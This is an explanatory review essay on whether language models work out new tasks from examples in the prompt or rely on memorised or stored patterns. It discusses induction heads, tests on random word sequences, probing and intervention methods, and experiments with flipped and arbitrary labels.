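# Do language models work out a new task from context, or continue text they have memorised?

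## The question and three rival explanations

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task from examples or instructions in its input, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training fixed. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, defined the term when they introduced GPT-3, a model from the company OpenAI. A small example shows what it covers:

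```
lamp window coat → window
spoon ladder cloud → ladder
copper tiger salt →
```

Suppose a model continues the prompt with "tiger". The prompt never states the rule, which is to repeat the second word of each list. Each line with an answer is a demonstration, and this prompt has two, so it is a 2-shot prompt. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) used a test of this form called Word Index. Researchers disagree about how a model gets from the two demonstrations to "tiger", including whether it works out the task or relies on text it has memorised.

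### What happens inside the model

Developers train a language model to take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that this objective leads models to adapt to context, even though it doesn't specify any tasks. Training text comes from many different sources, and a model that detects which kind of source a text comes from will predict the next token better. Their argument explains why predictions improve as the context grows. It covers contexts like those in training, so it doesn't establish what happens with a task that training never contained.

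Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At each layer the network holds a list of numbers for every token, the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describe how each layer adds to this list instead of replacing it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

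Attention moves information between positions. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then adds up information from them in proportion to those weights. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and each head can extract different information. The feed-forward part then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the hidden state at the final token, here the last arrow, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The demonstrations can affect the score for "tiger" only through information that attention carries to that arrow.

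Researchers can't read a hidden state by eye, so they train a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts some fact, such as whether a prompt's answers are second words or third words. They also use interventions, in which they replace, add to or delete part of a hidden state while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

### Three ways to arrive at "tiger"

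Memorised continuation means that the model produces the answer because the same or closely similar text was in its training data. Task retrieval means that the model learned the rule in training and the demonstrations only indicate which of its stored rules to use. For example, it may have learned to copy an item from a fixed position, a pattern common in tables and computer code. Task learning means that the model works out from the context a mapping or rule that it did not learn in training.

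Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the distinction between retrieval and learning a formal version for classification tasks. Write x for an input and y for its label. In what they call task recognition, the prediction depends on the demonstrated inputs and the demonstrated labels, but not on which label goes with which input:

p(y | x_test, {(x_i, y_i)}) = p(y | x_test, {x_i}, {y_i})

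Film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if the labels are shuffled. To learn a new mapping, a model needs to see which label is paired with which review. Task retrieval can also depend on these pairs, because a model could use them to choose between stored rules. If it had learned in training both to label sentiment correctly and to label it backwards, it would need the pairs to determine which to do.

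The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Random words | A changed rule | More demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised continuation | Accuracy falls to guessing | Output keeps to the familiar continuation | Gains only where the prompt comes closer to stored text |
| Task retrieval | Accuracy holds, since a stored rule works on any words | Output follows another familiar rule, but not an unfamiliar one | Quick gains until the rule is clear, then a plateau |
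| Task learning | Accuracy holds | Output follows even an unfamiliar rule, given enough evidence | Gains continue for longer, especially with hard rules |

Random words can provide evidence against memorised continuation, but they can't distinguish retrieval from learning. That requires a rule the model is unlikely to have stored, and "repeat the third word" is too simple. "Repeat the second word if the first has an even number of letters, otherwise the third" is better, although its parts are all familiar. Pan and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be tracing the pattern back to concepts from training, which would make the "learning" an advanced form of recognition.

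A model that improves with more demonstrations isn't necessarily working out a new task. The two demonstrations above also fit the rule "repeat the longest word", which would give "copper". Adding "blanket fig stone → fig" rules that out, and this would help a model that only retrieves stored rules just as it would help a learner. Memorisation can also produce gains. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that demonstrations bring memorised training data to the surface, and that this effect correlated very strongly with performance when demonstrations beat a prompt without any. The correlation doesn't establish that memorised text caused the gains, but it means a gain alone can't rule memorisation out.

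### What counts as new, and what counts as memorised

A "novel task" can be new in different ways. Sometimes only the tokens are new. Perhaps nobody has ever written "copper tiger salt", but picking the second item of a list is a familiar task. In other tests the mapping is new, for instance if the answer is K whenever the second word names an animal and Q otherwise. Sorting words by meaning is familiar, but only the prompt links animals to K. Old associations can still affect the answers in these tests. Pan and colleagues noticed that the label "0" is already associated with "negative", so they drew a new assignment of symbols to labels for every prompt.

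The strongest claim, that the kind of problem has no counterpart in the training data, is also the hardest to establish. Training sets run to billions or trillions of tokens, and they are far easier to search for a string than for an idea. Success with new tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve new kinds of problem.

"Memorised" is similarly ambiguous. Niu and colleagues use it both when the training data contains the exact prompt and answer and when it contains text with similar n-gram statistics, meaning similar frequencies of short runs of tokens. They contrast both cases with a genuinely acquired ability. But the stored skills that task retrieval depends on also come from training, and a sceptic may call their use memorisation too.

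In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) discusses the strict version of the memorisation view, in which a model is a huge look-up table of inputs and outputs. Such a model would have no output for an unseen prompt, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 13. A looser version allows approximate matches. A translator that has stored "kitten" with the French *chaton* might also give *chaton* for "kitty", which it has not seen, because the two words share pairs of letters. Yetman replies that this looser version is no longer a rival to internal representation, since the stored letter patterns that the system compares new words with are plausibly learned representations themselves.

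These senses of "memorised" matter for the word lists because the test doesn't rule out all of them. Random words rule out verbatim recall, but word statistics could still help, because ordinary text often repeats a recent word. A model that had learned only this pattern might repeat some word from the last list and hit "tiger" one time in three. The score to beat is therefore one third, rather than the tiny chance of drawing the right token from the whole vocabulary. A model with a stored skill of copying the second item would pass the test easily.

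### When an internal state is an estimate of the task

A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who is asked to fetch her children from school while driving home from work, though she has never driven there from work. If she arrives with the children, she may have used a map, or she may have turned right at every corner and reached the school by luck. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) report a related gap in four open models, which often labelled new cases correctly but failed to state the rule behind the labels. This doesn't prove that the models lacked the rule, since a model might hold information it can't put into words.

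So researchers look in the model's hidden states for a task estimate, an internal state that reflects which task the context implies, changes with the evidence and affects the output. Four conditions make this idea testable, but a state could meet any one of them without being a task estimate.

The hidden state should track the evidence. It should reflect both "second word" and "longest word" while the demonstrations fit both, then shift towards "second word" after "blanket fig stone → fig". But almost everything in a hidden state changes when the prompt changes. The state would also shift if it tracked only the number of lines or the appearance of a short word.

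A probe should be able to read the task from the state. But Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that because researchers train the probe separately from the model, its success shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it. A powerful probe may also have memorised its own training examples. To check for this, researchers can use a control task, in which they give the probe random labels that it can only memorise, then subtract its score on these from its score on the real labels. Barez and colleagues add that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use.

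*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small numerical example of how much a model's output can differ from what a probe can read in its hidden state. Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability and marks which of two answers is right. The hidden state holds Z exactly. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0, and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. Answer 0 always scores higher, so the model always chooses it and is wrong half the time, even though answer 1's score reveals the right answer. An inert representation is information that a probe can read but the model does not use for the task at hand.

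Changing the hidden state should change the output in the way the hypothesis predicts. To test this, researchers can take a second prompt that ends in the same list, "copper tiger salt", but whose demonstrations all repeat the third word. They then copy its hidden state at the last arrow into the original prompt. If the output changes from "tiger" to "salt", the state affects the output, but it may have carried only the finished answer "salt" and no rule. A null result is also hard to interpret, because networks often have several routes to the same output, and a spare one may take over when researchers block another.

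Finally, the hidden state should work on new inputs. If a researcher puts the same state into a prompt that ends in "maple drum oyster", the model should write "oyster". This would rule out the possibility that the state only stores the word "salt". But a researcher who searched long enough might find a set of numbers that makes the model repeat the third word of any list, even though the model never produces those numbers from demonstrations. Those numbers would be useful for controlling the model's output, but they wouldn't be an estimate, because the model wouldn't have derived them from evidence.

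Yetman proposes a similar set of conditions for saying that a state represents something: it carries information, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman considers these conditions jointly sufficient but does not claim that each is necessary. The philosopher Harding had earlier also required that the state be capable of misrepresenting. Yetman drops this requirement, arguing that an accurate map used badly leads to failure and a mostly wrong one can still get a driver home. The possibility of error still matters for task estimates. A model that settled on "longest word" after two demonstrations and wrote "copper" would still have an estimate of the intended task, though a wrong one.

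Even when a probe can read information from a model, the model may not use it, and a model that does use it may not be able to use it for a new purpose. For example, a model might always repeat the second word correctly but be unable to state the rule or apply it to the words of an ordinary sentence. The same cautions apply to estimates of role, meaning the speaker, character or conversational position whose text the context calls for.

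### The dispute since 2020

Brown and colleagues intended their term to be neutral about whether a model learns new tasks or recognises old ones. They described a spectrum from recognising demonstrations just like those in training to learning a skill entirely afresh, and expected GPT-3's place on it to vary by task. They thought that unscrambling words and defining nonsense words were probably learned afresh, but that the ability to translate clearly had to come from training.

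Retrieval soon became a leading explanation. In 2021 Xie and colleagues modelled in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the prompt helps the model locate a concept it had already acquired. In 2022 Min and colleagues found that random labels in the demonstrations did little harm to performance on many tasks. In an interview for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, Sewon Min argued that if learning means gaining a new intrinsic ability, it requires updates to the weights, and that demonstrations mainly help the model locate abilities it already has. Part of this disagreement is about the word "learning". In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that a model can efficiently pick up tasks from a prompt when its training data is a mixture of hidden tasks, and concluded that the process is more about identifying a task than learning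 it. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the training data already contained the tasks.

Other researchers found mechanisms that looked more like learning. A team at the AI company Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Akyürek and colleagues gave evidence that small transformers can run standard learning algorithms on the examples in a prompt. By 2023, Pan and colleagues had concluded that models both recognise familiar tasks and learn new mappings. Even small models can recognise tasks, and this ability improves little with model size or extra demonstrations, whereas the ability to learn new mappings improves with both.

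Researchers still disagree. Golchin and colleagues revived the case for memorisation in 2024. Niu and colleagues responded that models can follow patterns in random token sequences. Models do this less well with rare tokens, which is odd if they are applying a general symbolic rule. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, accepts that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but finds that it has limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

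Retrieval and learning lead to different predictions, but work on small transformers suggests that they may not correspond to separate parts of the network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes four circuits that implement different forms of in-context learning. One of them, the "task recognition head", handles tasks that the network memorised in training. It can also generalise to new tasks, but under stricter conditions than an induction-type circuit needs.

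## Tests on random sequences that training data cannot contain

If a benchmark is public, its questions and answers may be somewhere in a model's training data. To avoid this problem, Niu and colleagues built four tests from words that they drew at random, with no regard for sense. A string of twenty such words has practically no chance of appearing in any training set, so a model can't have memorised how it continues. (Two further tests, translating words and swapping the capitals of two countries, draw on knowledge from training.)

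They ran the tests on Pythia, a family of ten open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (another name for weights), and on four models from Meta's Llama 3 series. Pythia dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, so these are old and mostly small models. Each score comes from 1,000 prompts, and an answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right token a higher probability than any other. Some of the results, as percentages:

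| Test | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy a ten-word sequence | 52 | 99 | 99.9 | 100 |
| The same, with ten random words inserted | 9 | 45 | 71 | 94 |
| Detect a word, no distractors | 55 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Detect a word, ten distractors | 37 | 66 | 67 | 72 |
| Pick the first of four words | 21 | 62 | 78 | 88 |
| Pick the second | 3 | 13 | 22 | 40 |
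| Pick the third | 2 | 23 | 30 | 34 |
| Pick the fourth | 16 | 63 | 90 | 99 |

### Copying a random sequence

In the simplest test, the prompt contains a random sequence, one target word, some filler and then the same sequence again. The model should then produce the target word. With sequences of five, ten or twenty words and filler of the same length, every Pythia model from 410 million parameters up scored between 93 and 100%. The 160-million-parameter model scored 45 to 60%, and the three smallest models scored below 8%.

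Researchers understand this ability fairly well. It depends on induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose a prompt contains "engine Tuesday" somewhere and ends with "engine". Two attention heads in different layers work together:

1. In the earlier layer, one head attends from each token to the token before it and copies information about that token forward. The hidden state at "Tuesday" now records that "engine" came just before.
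2. In the later layer, the induction head starts from the final "engine" and looks for a position whose hidden state records "engine" as the previous token. It therefore attends to "Tuesday".
3. The induction head copies "Tuesday" to the final position, which raises the score of "Tuesday" as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the process takes two layers because "Tuesday" and the second "engine" share no information at the start.

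Disabling these heads confirms that models rely on them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted synthetic token sequences. The performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to predict the tokens. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

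Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words by meaning rather than token by token. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it exactly. Nonsense has no meaning to paraphrase, so copying it depends on the token-level heads. Ordinary models spread this copying across many heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a component dedicated to copying. These models repeated random sequences better than ordinary models and had far fewer induction heads.

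Near-perfect copying of random strings rules out memorised continuation, even continuation based on the frequencies of short runs of tokens, because those frequencies carry no information about the next word in a random string. But a model can copy without working out which of several tasks to do. An induction head performs the same operation on every prompt, and the prompt only supplies the words to copy.

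The evidence in the prompt affects how readily a model copies. When the repeated sequence was a single word, with ten words of filler, Llama-3.1-8B gave the target 92% of the time. The version that Meta had trained to follow instructions did so only 40% of the time, but reached 97% when the sequence was two words long. Ordinary text constantly reuses words and then continues differently, so one repeated word is weak evidence that a passage is repeating, and a good predictor shouldn't always copy after one match. The instruction-trained model's higher rate with two words looks a little like weighing evidence about the task, but it could also come from several attention heads that each match a different number of preceding words.

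Niu and colleagues broke up the sequence by inserting random words, different ones each time, but kept the word just before the target the same. An induction head that matched only this word could still have predicted the target. Yet inserting ten words cut Pythia-12B's accuracy from 99.9% to 71%, which suggests that the near-perfect scores depended on longer matches.

### Working out which word to pick

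In the detection test, the label after each list depends on which word the list contains. For instance, lists containing "violet" might have the label "engine" in the demonstrations. Without distractors, this is again close to copying, because the list is just that word. With ten distractors, Pythia-12B scored 67%. There are two labels, so always giving the same one would score about 50%.

The position test is better evidence of whether a model infers a rule. It is the "tiger" task with four words in each list instead of three, so picking a word at random would score 25%. Pythia-12B scored 78%, 22%, 30% and 90% for the four positions, so it did about as well as chance on the middle two.

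The demonstrations clearly made a difference when the answer was the first or last word. If a model's choices didn't depend on the demonstrations, and it picked the last word 70% of the time under every rule, for example, its four scores could add up to at most 100%, because any choice that is right under one rule is wrong under the other three. Pythia-12B's scores add up to 220%. Its two middle scores add up to only 52%, however, and give no sign that it could tell "second" from "third". Ruling out the first and last words and guessing between the other two would have scored about 50% on each.

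The first and last words may be easier because they have fixed neighbours. The first always comes just after the break between demonstrations and the last just before the arrow, while a middle word has only random words around it. An attention head that matched neighbours could handle both ends without representing "first" or "last".

The low middle scores are also ambiguous, because a model might infer the rule "second word" and then fail to locate the second word. Stating the rule in the prompt would help to separate failures to infer the rule from failures to apply it.

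Results on longer lists suggest that the models do have some idea of position. With twenty words, where chance is 5%, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.6% on the last word and 48% on the first. It scored between 5 and 26% on each of the other eighteen, with most of the better scores in the second half of the list. Those eighteen scores add up to 209%, which is more than the model could get from a fixed habit of choosing certain positions regardless of the question. The model may have a rough estimate of where the answer lies and often pick a neighbouring word, but confirming this would take a breakdown of its wrong answers.

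Larger models do well when the choice of rule is simpler. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two demonstrations of a pattern, either ABA ("lamp coat lamp") or ABB ("lamp coat coat"), followed by the first two words of a new example. The model completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time. An ordinary induction head can't do this, because the words in the new example haven't appeared earlier in the prompt.

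Interventions on the model pointed to three stages. Heads in early layers mark each word with its role in the pattern, A or B. Heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads fetch the word that has that role. To separate the role from the word, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts in which the same word was A in one and B in the other. Copying the activity of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other pushed the output towards the other rule's answer. The copied activity comes close to an estimate of the task, since it depends on the demonstrations and affects the output. But there were only two rules, "repeat the first" and "repeat the last", so guessing between the two words would be right half the time. These are also the two rules that Pythia-12B handled well in lists of four.

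The failure in the middle of the list is therefore a result about models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 12 billion parameters. Newer models may well do better, and a model that writes out its reasoning could number the words.

### Why rare tokens are harder to copy

Olsson and colleagues wrote that the induction rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". Niu and colleagues tested this by asking models to copy sequences of rarer tokens. Counting every token in a huge training set takes too much computation, and many developers don't release their data, so the researchers used each token's number in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, as a stand-in for its frequency. The common kind of tokenizer starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, numbering the tokens as it goes, so a low number usually means a common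 token.

They divided the token numbers into blocks of 1,000, drew random tokens from one block at a time and measured how well the models copied them. Accuracy fell as the token numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.70 for the Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and −0.76 for the 12-billion-parameter one. For the Llama models, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.94 over the first 100,000 tokens, and accuracy then dropped sharply where Meta had added 28,000 rarer, non-English tokens. The larger Pythia models copied ordinary whole words with 98.6 to 99.9% accuracy, which was higher than for any block.

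These correlations measure how consistently accuracy falls, not how much it falls. The tokenizer number is also an imperfect stand-in for a token's frequency in the training data, because developers often build the tokenizer from different text. Frequency was not the only difference between the whole words and the tokens in the blocks, since many tokens are only fragments of words.

More training reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The strength of the correlation was about 0.95 when copying first appeared, after roughly 1,000 training steps. It fell to about 0.7 by 20,000 steps and stayed there until training ended at 143,000. The gap between common and rare tokens was similar in models of different sizes.

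Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither recall nor a symbolic algorithm, but a form of generalisation that still depends on training statistics. The copying results are strong evidence against recall. Whether they also rule out a symbolic algorithm depends on what the term means. If it means a procedure that works equally well on all tokens, the frequency effect refutes it. But a network could apply one procedure to every token and still make more mistakes on rare ones. An induction head finds a match by comparing lists of numbers, and training has fewer chances to give a rare token a distinctive list. The head may then attend to the wrong place. Even if it copies the right information, the last layer may give a rare token too low a score.

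Niu and colleagues also say the effect depends on co-occurrence, meaning how often tokens appear together. Their experiment varied how common each token was but combined the tokens at random, so it can't show that co-occurrence matters.

A test is more informative when a statistical shortcut and the real rule lead to different answers. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, set up such a test with small models trained from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. In some runs, half of the words appeared only in role A during training and half only in role B, so a model could succeed just by learning which word went with which role. The researchers then tested the models with the roles reversed. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words did very well on prompts like those in training but failed the reversed ones. Models with a larger vocabulary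 passed both.

Li and Webb also checked for the rule inside the network by changing its hidden states. At the third word of the demonstration, they subtracted the average hidden state for one role and added the average for the other, then counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. It switched 5% of the time with 100 words and two rules, 95% of the time after training on ten rules, and close to 100% of the time with vocabularies of 500 words or more. Some models that began with a shortcut developed the rule-based mechanism if training continued well after they had become accurate.

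A model can reach high accuracy through either mechanism, and varied training data makes the rule more likely. Web text is very varied, which gives some reason to expect rule-like mechanisms in ordinary language models too, although a two-rule puzzle is weak evidence about such models. An imperfectly executed rule would explain the frequency effect at least as well as a shortcut would.

### Invented words and rules

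Random strings combine words in unfamiliar ways but follow very simple rules. Other tests use stranger rules. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to GPT-4o, Qwen, OLMo and Llama without giving any examples of the output. In one test, they compared two prompts that both listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt asked for an ordinary English story, those pairs made up about 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical output. When the prompt presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, they made up 57%, so merely seeing the letters doesn't explain the result. The Llama model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two requests.

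Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether stored word statistics could have helped the models. For twelve versions of their translation prompts, they used runs of tokens in large training sets to find the most likely next token. Only one version gave a token from the correct answer, and none did once token order was taken into account. Some of the models still produced exact translations, even in a language whose correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. This is good evidence against memorisation, even in the looser sense. But the prompts stated the rules, so the models had to follow them rather than infer them.

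In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) named operations on numbers with invented words such as "brindlex", and models had to work out each operation from 50 worked examples. With no change to their weights, three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answered every question correctly when the word stood for a rule that turned one number into another. Llama-3.2-1B got about 15% right. When the word meant multiplication, the Qwen3 models scored between 51 and 66% and Llama-3.2-1B about 2%. As in the position test, a small model could make these errors because it did not recognise the operation, or because it recognised multiplication but got a calculation such as 42 × 27 wrong.

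In the hardest task, the model had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract them depending on the result. Llama-3.2-1B scored 81% on this task, but only 41% and 61% in two runs of a task that required just the addition or subtraction. Scores on such tests evidently depend on more than the difficulty of the rule.

Most of these tasks are only partly new. "Brindlex" is a new word for an old operation, so task retrieval could be enough once the examples show which operation it names. The compare-then-calculate rule is a better candidate for task learning, because it joins familiar steps in a combination the model may never have seen. Structure that exists only in the prompt seems even harder. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues found that models often can't use the layouts they pick up from random walks (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026).

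## Tests that set the examples against what the model already knows

Conflict tests use a task for which the model has already learned an answer in training. The researcher writes a prompt that calls for a different answer, then checks which of the two the model gives. Prompts made entirely of random words create no such conflict, because training gives the model no answer to them.

### One flipped prompt, three explanations

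Film reviews make a simple example. These demonstrations have the usual labels the wrong way round:

```
Warm, funny and beautifully acted → negative
Two hours of my life I won't get back → positive
The best thing she has ever made → negative
A dull script and a worse ending → positive
I left the cinema smiling →
```

The demonstrations call for "negative", while ordinary usage calls for "positive".

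A model that continues memorised text should write "positive", because the text it has stored pairs praise with that word.

Task retrieval could produce either "positive" or "negative". If the model recognises sentiment classification but ignores which label goes with which review, it answers "positive". But web text contains many antonym lists, so the model may have a stored rule for giving opposites. If the demonstrations trigger that rule, it answers "negative".

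Task learning gives "negative" too, as long as four demonstrations are enough evidence for the new mapping.

So an answer of "negative" is evidence against memorised continuation and against recognition that doesn't use the pairs, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the swap from the examples or applied a stored rule of opposites. An answer of "positive" could mean that the model didn't detect the swap, or that it did but gave more weight to the words' usual meaning. A single answer could also be luck, so researchers run many prompts and score the answers against the true labels. With two labels, a model unaffected by the swap keeps its usual accuracy, one that answers at random scores about 50%, and one that follows the swap scores well below 50%.

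### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

The debate about labels started with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested demonstrations with random labels. It covered six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. Demonstrations with only wrong labels still gave better results than no demonstrations, although one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification.

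Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the demonstrated inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The demonstrations apparently helped mostly by showing what kind of text and labels to expect, which is consistent with task retrieval.

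But random labels only weakly contradict what a model already knows. In a two-label task about half of them are correct, and together they don't support any rule, so even a model that could learn a new mapping would have none to learn. The experiment shows that models can do without correct pairs, but it doesn't show that they can't use them. Some of the models also did no better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their accuracy there.

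In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the demonstrations, as in the film reviews above, so that the examples consistently contradicted what the models already knew. They used six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations for each label. Scored against the correct labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correctly labelled demonstrations to 22.5% with flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have brought it down to 9.7%, so the model mostly followed the flipped labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, did no worse than guessing.

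Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the usual meaning of labels emerges as models get larger. The PaLM models give a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's, because OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of several of its models and Wei and colleagues had to assume their order. Training to follow instructions also made a difference. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained version of PaLM, never scored below chance. But this doesn't hold for all such training, since text-davinci-002 did score below chance and Wei and colleagues list it among OpenAI's instruction-trained models.

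Another test replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". Training links neither word to film reviews, so the labels no longer conflict with what the model already knows, and it can learn their meaning only from the demonstrations. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and rose well above it with 540 billion. The smallest Flan-PaLM, an instruction-trained version of PaLM, beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points with unrelated labels.

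Pan and colleagues combined these tests to measure recognition and learning separately. A model can use only recognition when the labels are random, only learning when they are arbitrary symbols, and both when they are correct. They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 datasets under all three conditions. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model, at 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance, and larger models did hardly better. With arbitrary symbols, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 to match their scores with correct, meaningful labels. Gains from size were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

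Later researchers found signs of the same split inside models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified separate attention heads for the two abilities and disabled them in turn. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstrated texts, leaving no mapping to learn, disabling the learning heads barely affected performance, but disabling the recognition heads severely reduced it. With arbitrary labels, performance depended on the learning heads instead. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

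The symbol test may measure something less than learning, since the labels are new but the classes are familiar. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested classes that models don't readily represent, such as whether a number is odd or which letter comes third in a word. Extra demonstrations didn't help the models with these classes. When they wrote the missing class information into the hidden states by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. They conclude that, at least in two-label tasks of this kind, the model looks up which label went with which class and doesn't fit a new rule.

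### Is there a size below which models can't follow flipped labels?

Newer experiments support the trend with size but not a sharp divide between small and large models. Gao and Gao wrote the same prompts with the natural label words and with those words exchanged, and ran them on four Qwen3 models. They measured the margin, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the model makes the label that the demonstrations call for than the other label. A margin of zero means the two are equally probable. Having both versions of each prompt let them separate two influences:

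natural-label margin = R + P

flipped-label margin = R − P

R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the label words.

| Model | R (demonstrations) | P (word meaning) | Flipped-label margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

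On flipped prompts, the demonstrations and word meaning influence the smallest model about equally in opposite directions, so it seems to ignore the demonstrations. Both influences grow with model size, but the influence of the demonstrations grows more. At 8 billion parameters, the flipped label is typically almost three times as probable as the usual one. The GPT-3 models whose accuracy fell to chance in 2023 may have been in a similar balance. If so, their accuracy doesn't show that they learned nothing from the prompt.

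Instruction training made the influence of the examples and the influence of word meaning each about 2.5 times stronger in Qwen3-4B, leaving their ratio almost unchanged. By contrast, it strengthened the influence of word meaning relative to that of the examples in Flan-PaLM.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label for 52.6% of the film reviews in the dataset SST-2. He concludes that prompts can't override label meanings in models of this size. But the same model labelled 92.5% of the reviews correctly when the demonstrations were correct, so the flipped ones had a large effect. He also used a quarter as many demonstrations as Wei and colleagues did for two-label tasks. (His headline result, an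 override rate of exactly zero, isn't evidence either way. It counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, and no answer can do that.)

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that some small models, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, do follow flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the text in the prompt. These models process text partly or wholly without attention, so they aren't a direct test of the trend in transformers. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) covers models with up to 235 billion parameters that take images as well as text. When a picture contradicted the answer that training favoured, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32.

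Label meanings have some influence even when models learn the new mapping. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared flipped and ordinary labels in LLaMA and Falcon models, using the longest prompts it tested for each model and task. The models usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels. If they had treated labels as arbitrary names, they would have performed equally well with both.

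The finding that random labels do little harm has held up, but the choice of labels can still matter. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave eight demonstrations the same label, such as "cat", and then described a dog. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters ranked "dog" above "cat" in at most 12% of cases. When Liu used five nonsense words as labels instead, models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

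Liu takes the nonsense result as evidence that models retrieve words from the demonstrated labels and don't infer a task. That seems too strong, because another nonsense word is a sensible prediction after eight examples with a nonsense word as the label. The "cat" result is also consistent with task inference, because "always answer cat" is a rule that fits eight "cat" labels. One "dog" label contradicts that rule, and Qwen3-8B chose "dog" 42% of the time when one of the eight labels was "dog" but never when all eight were "cat".

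### Familiar tasks under altered rules

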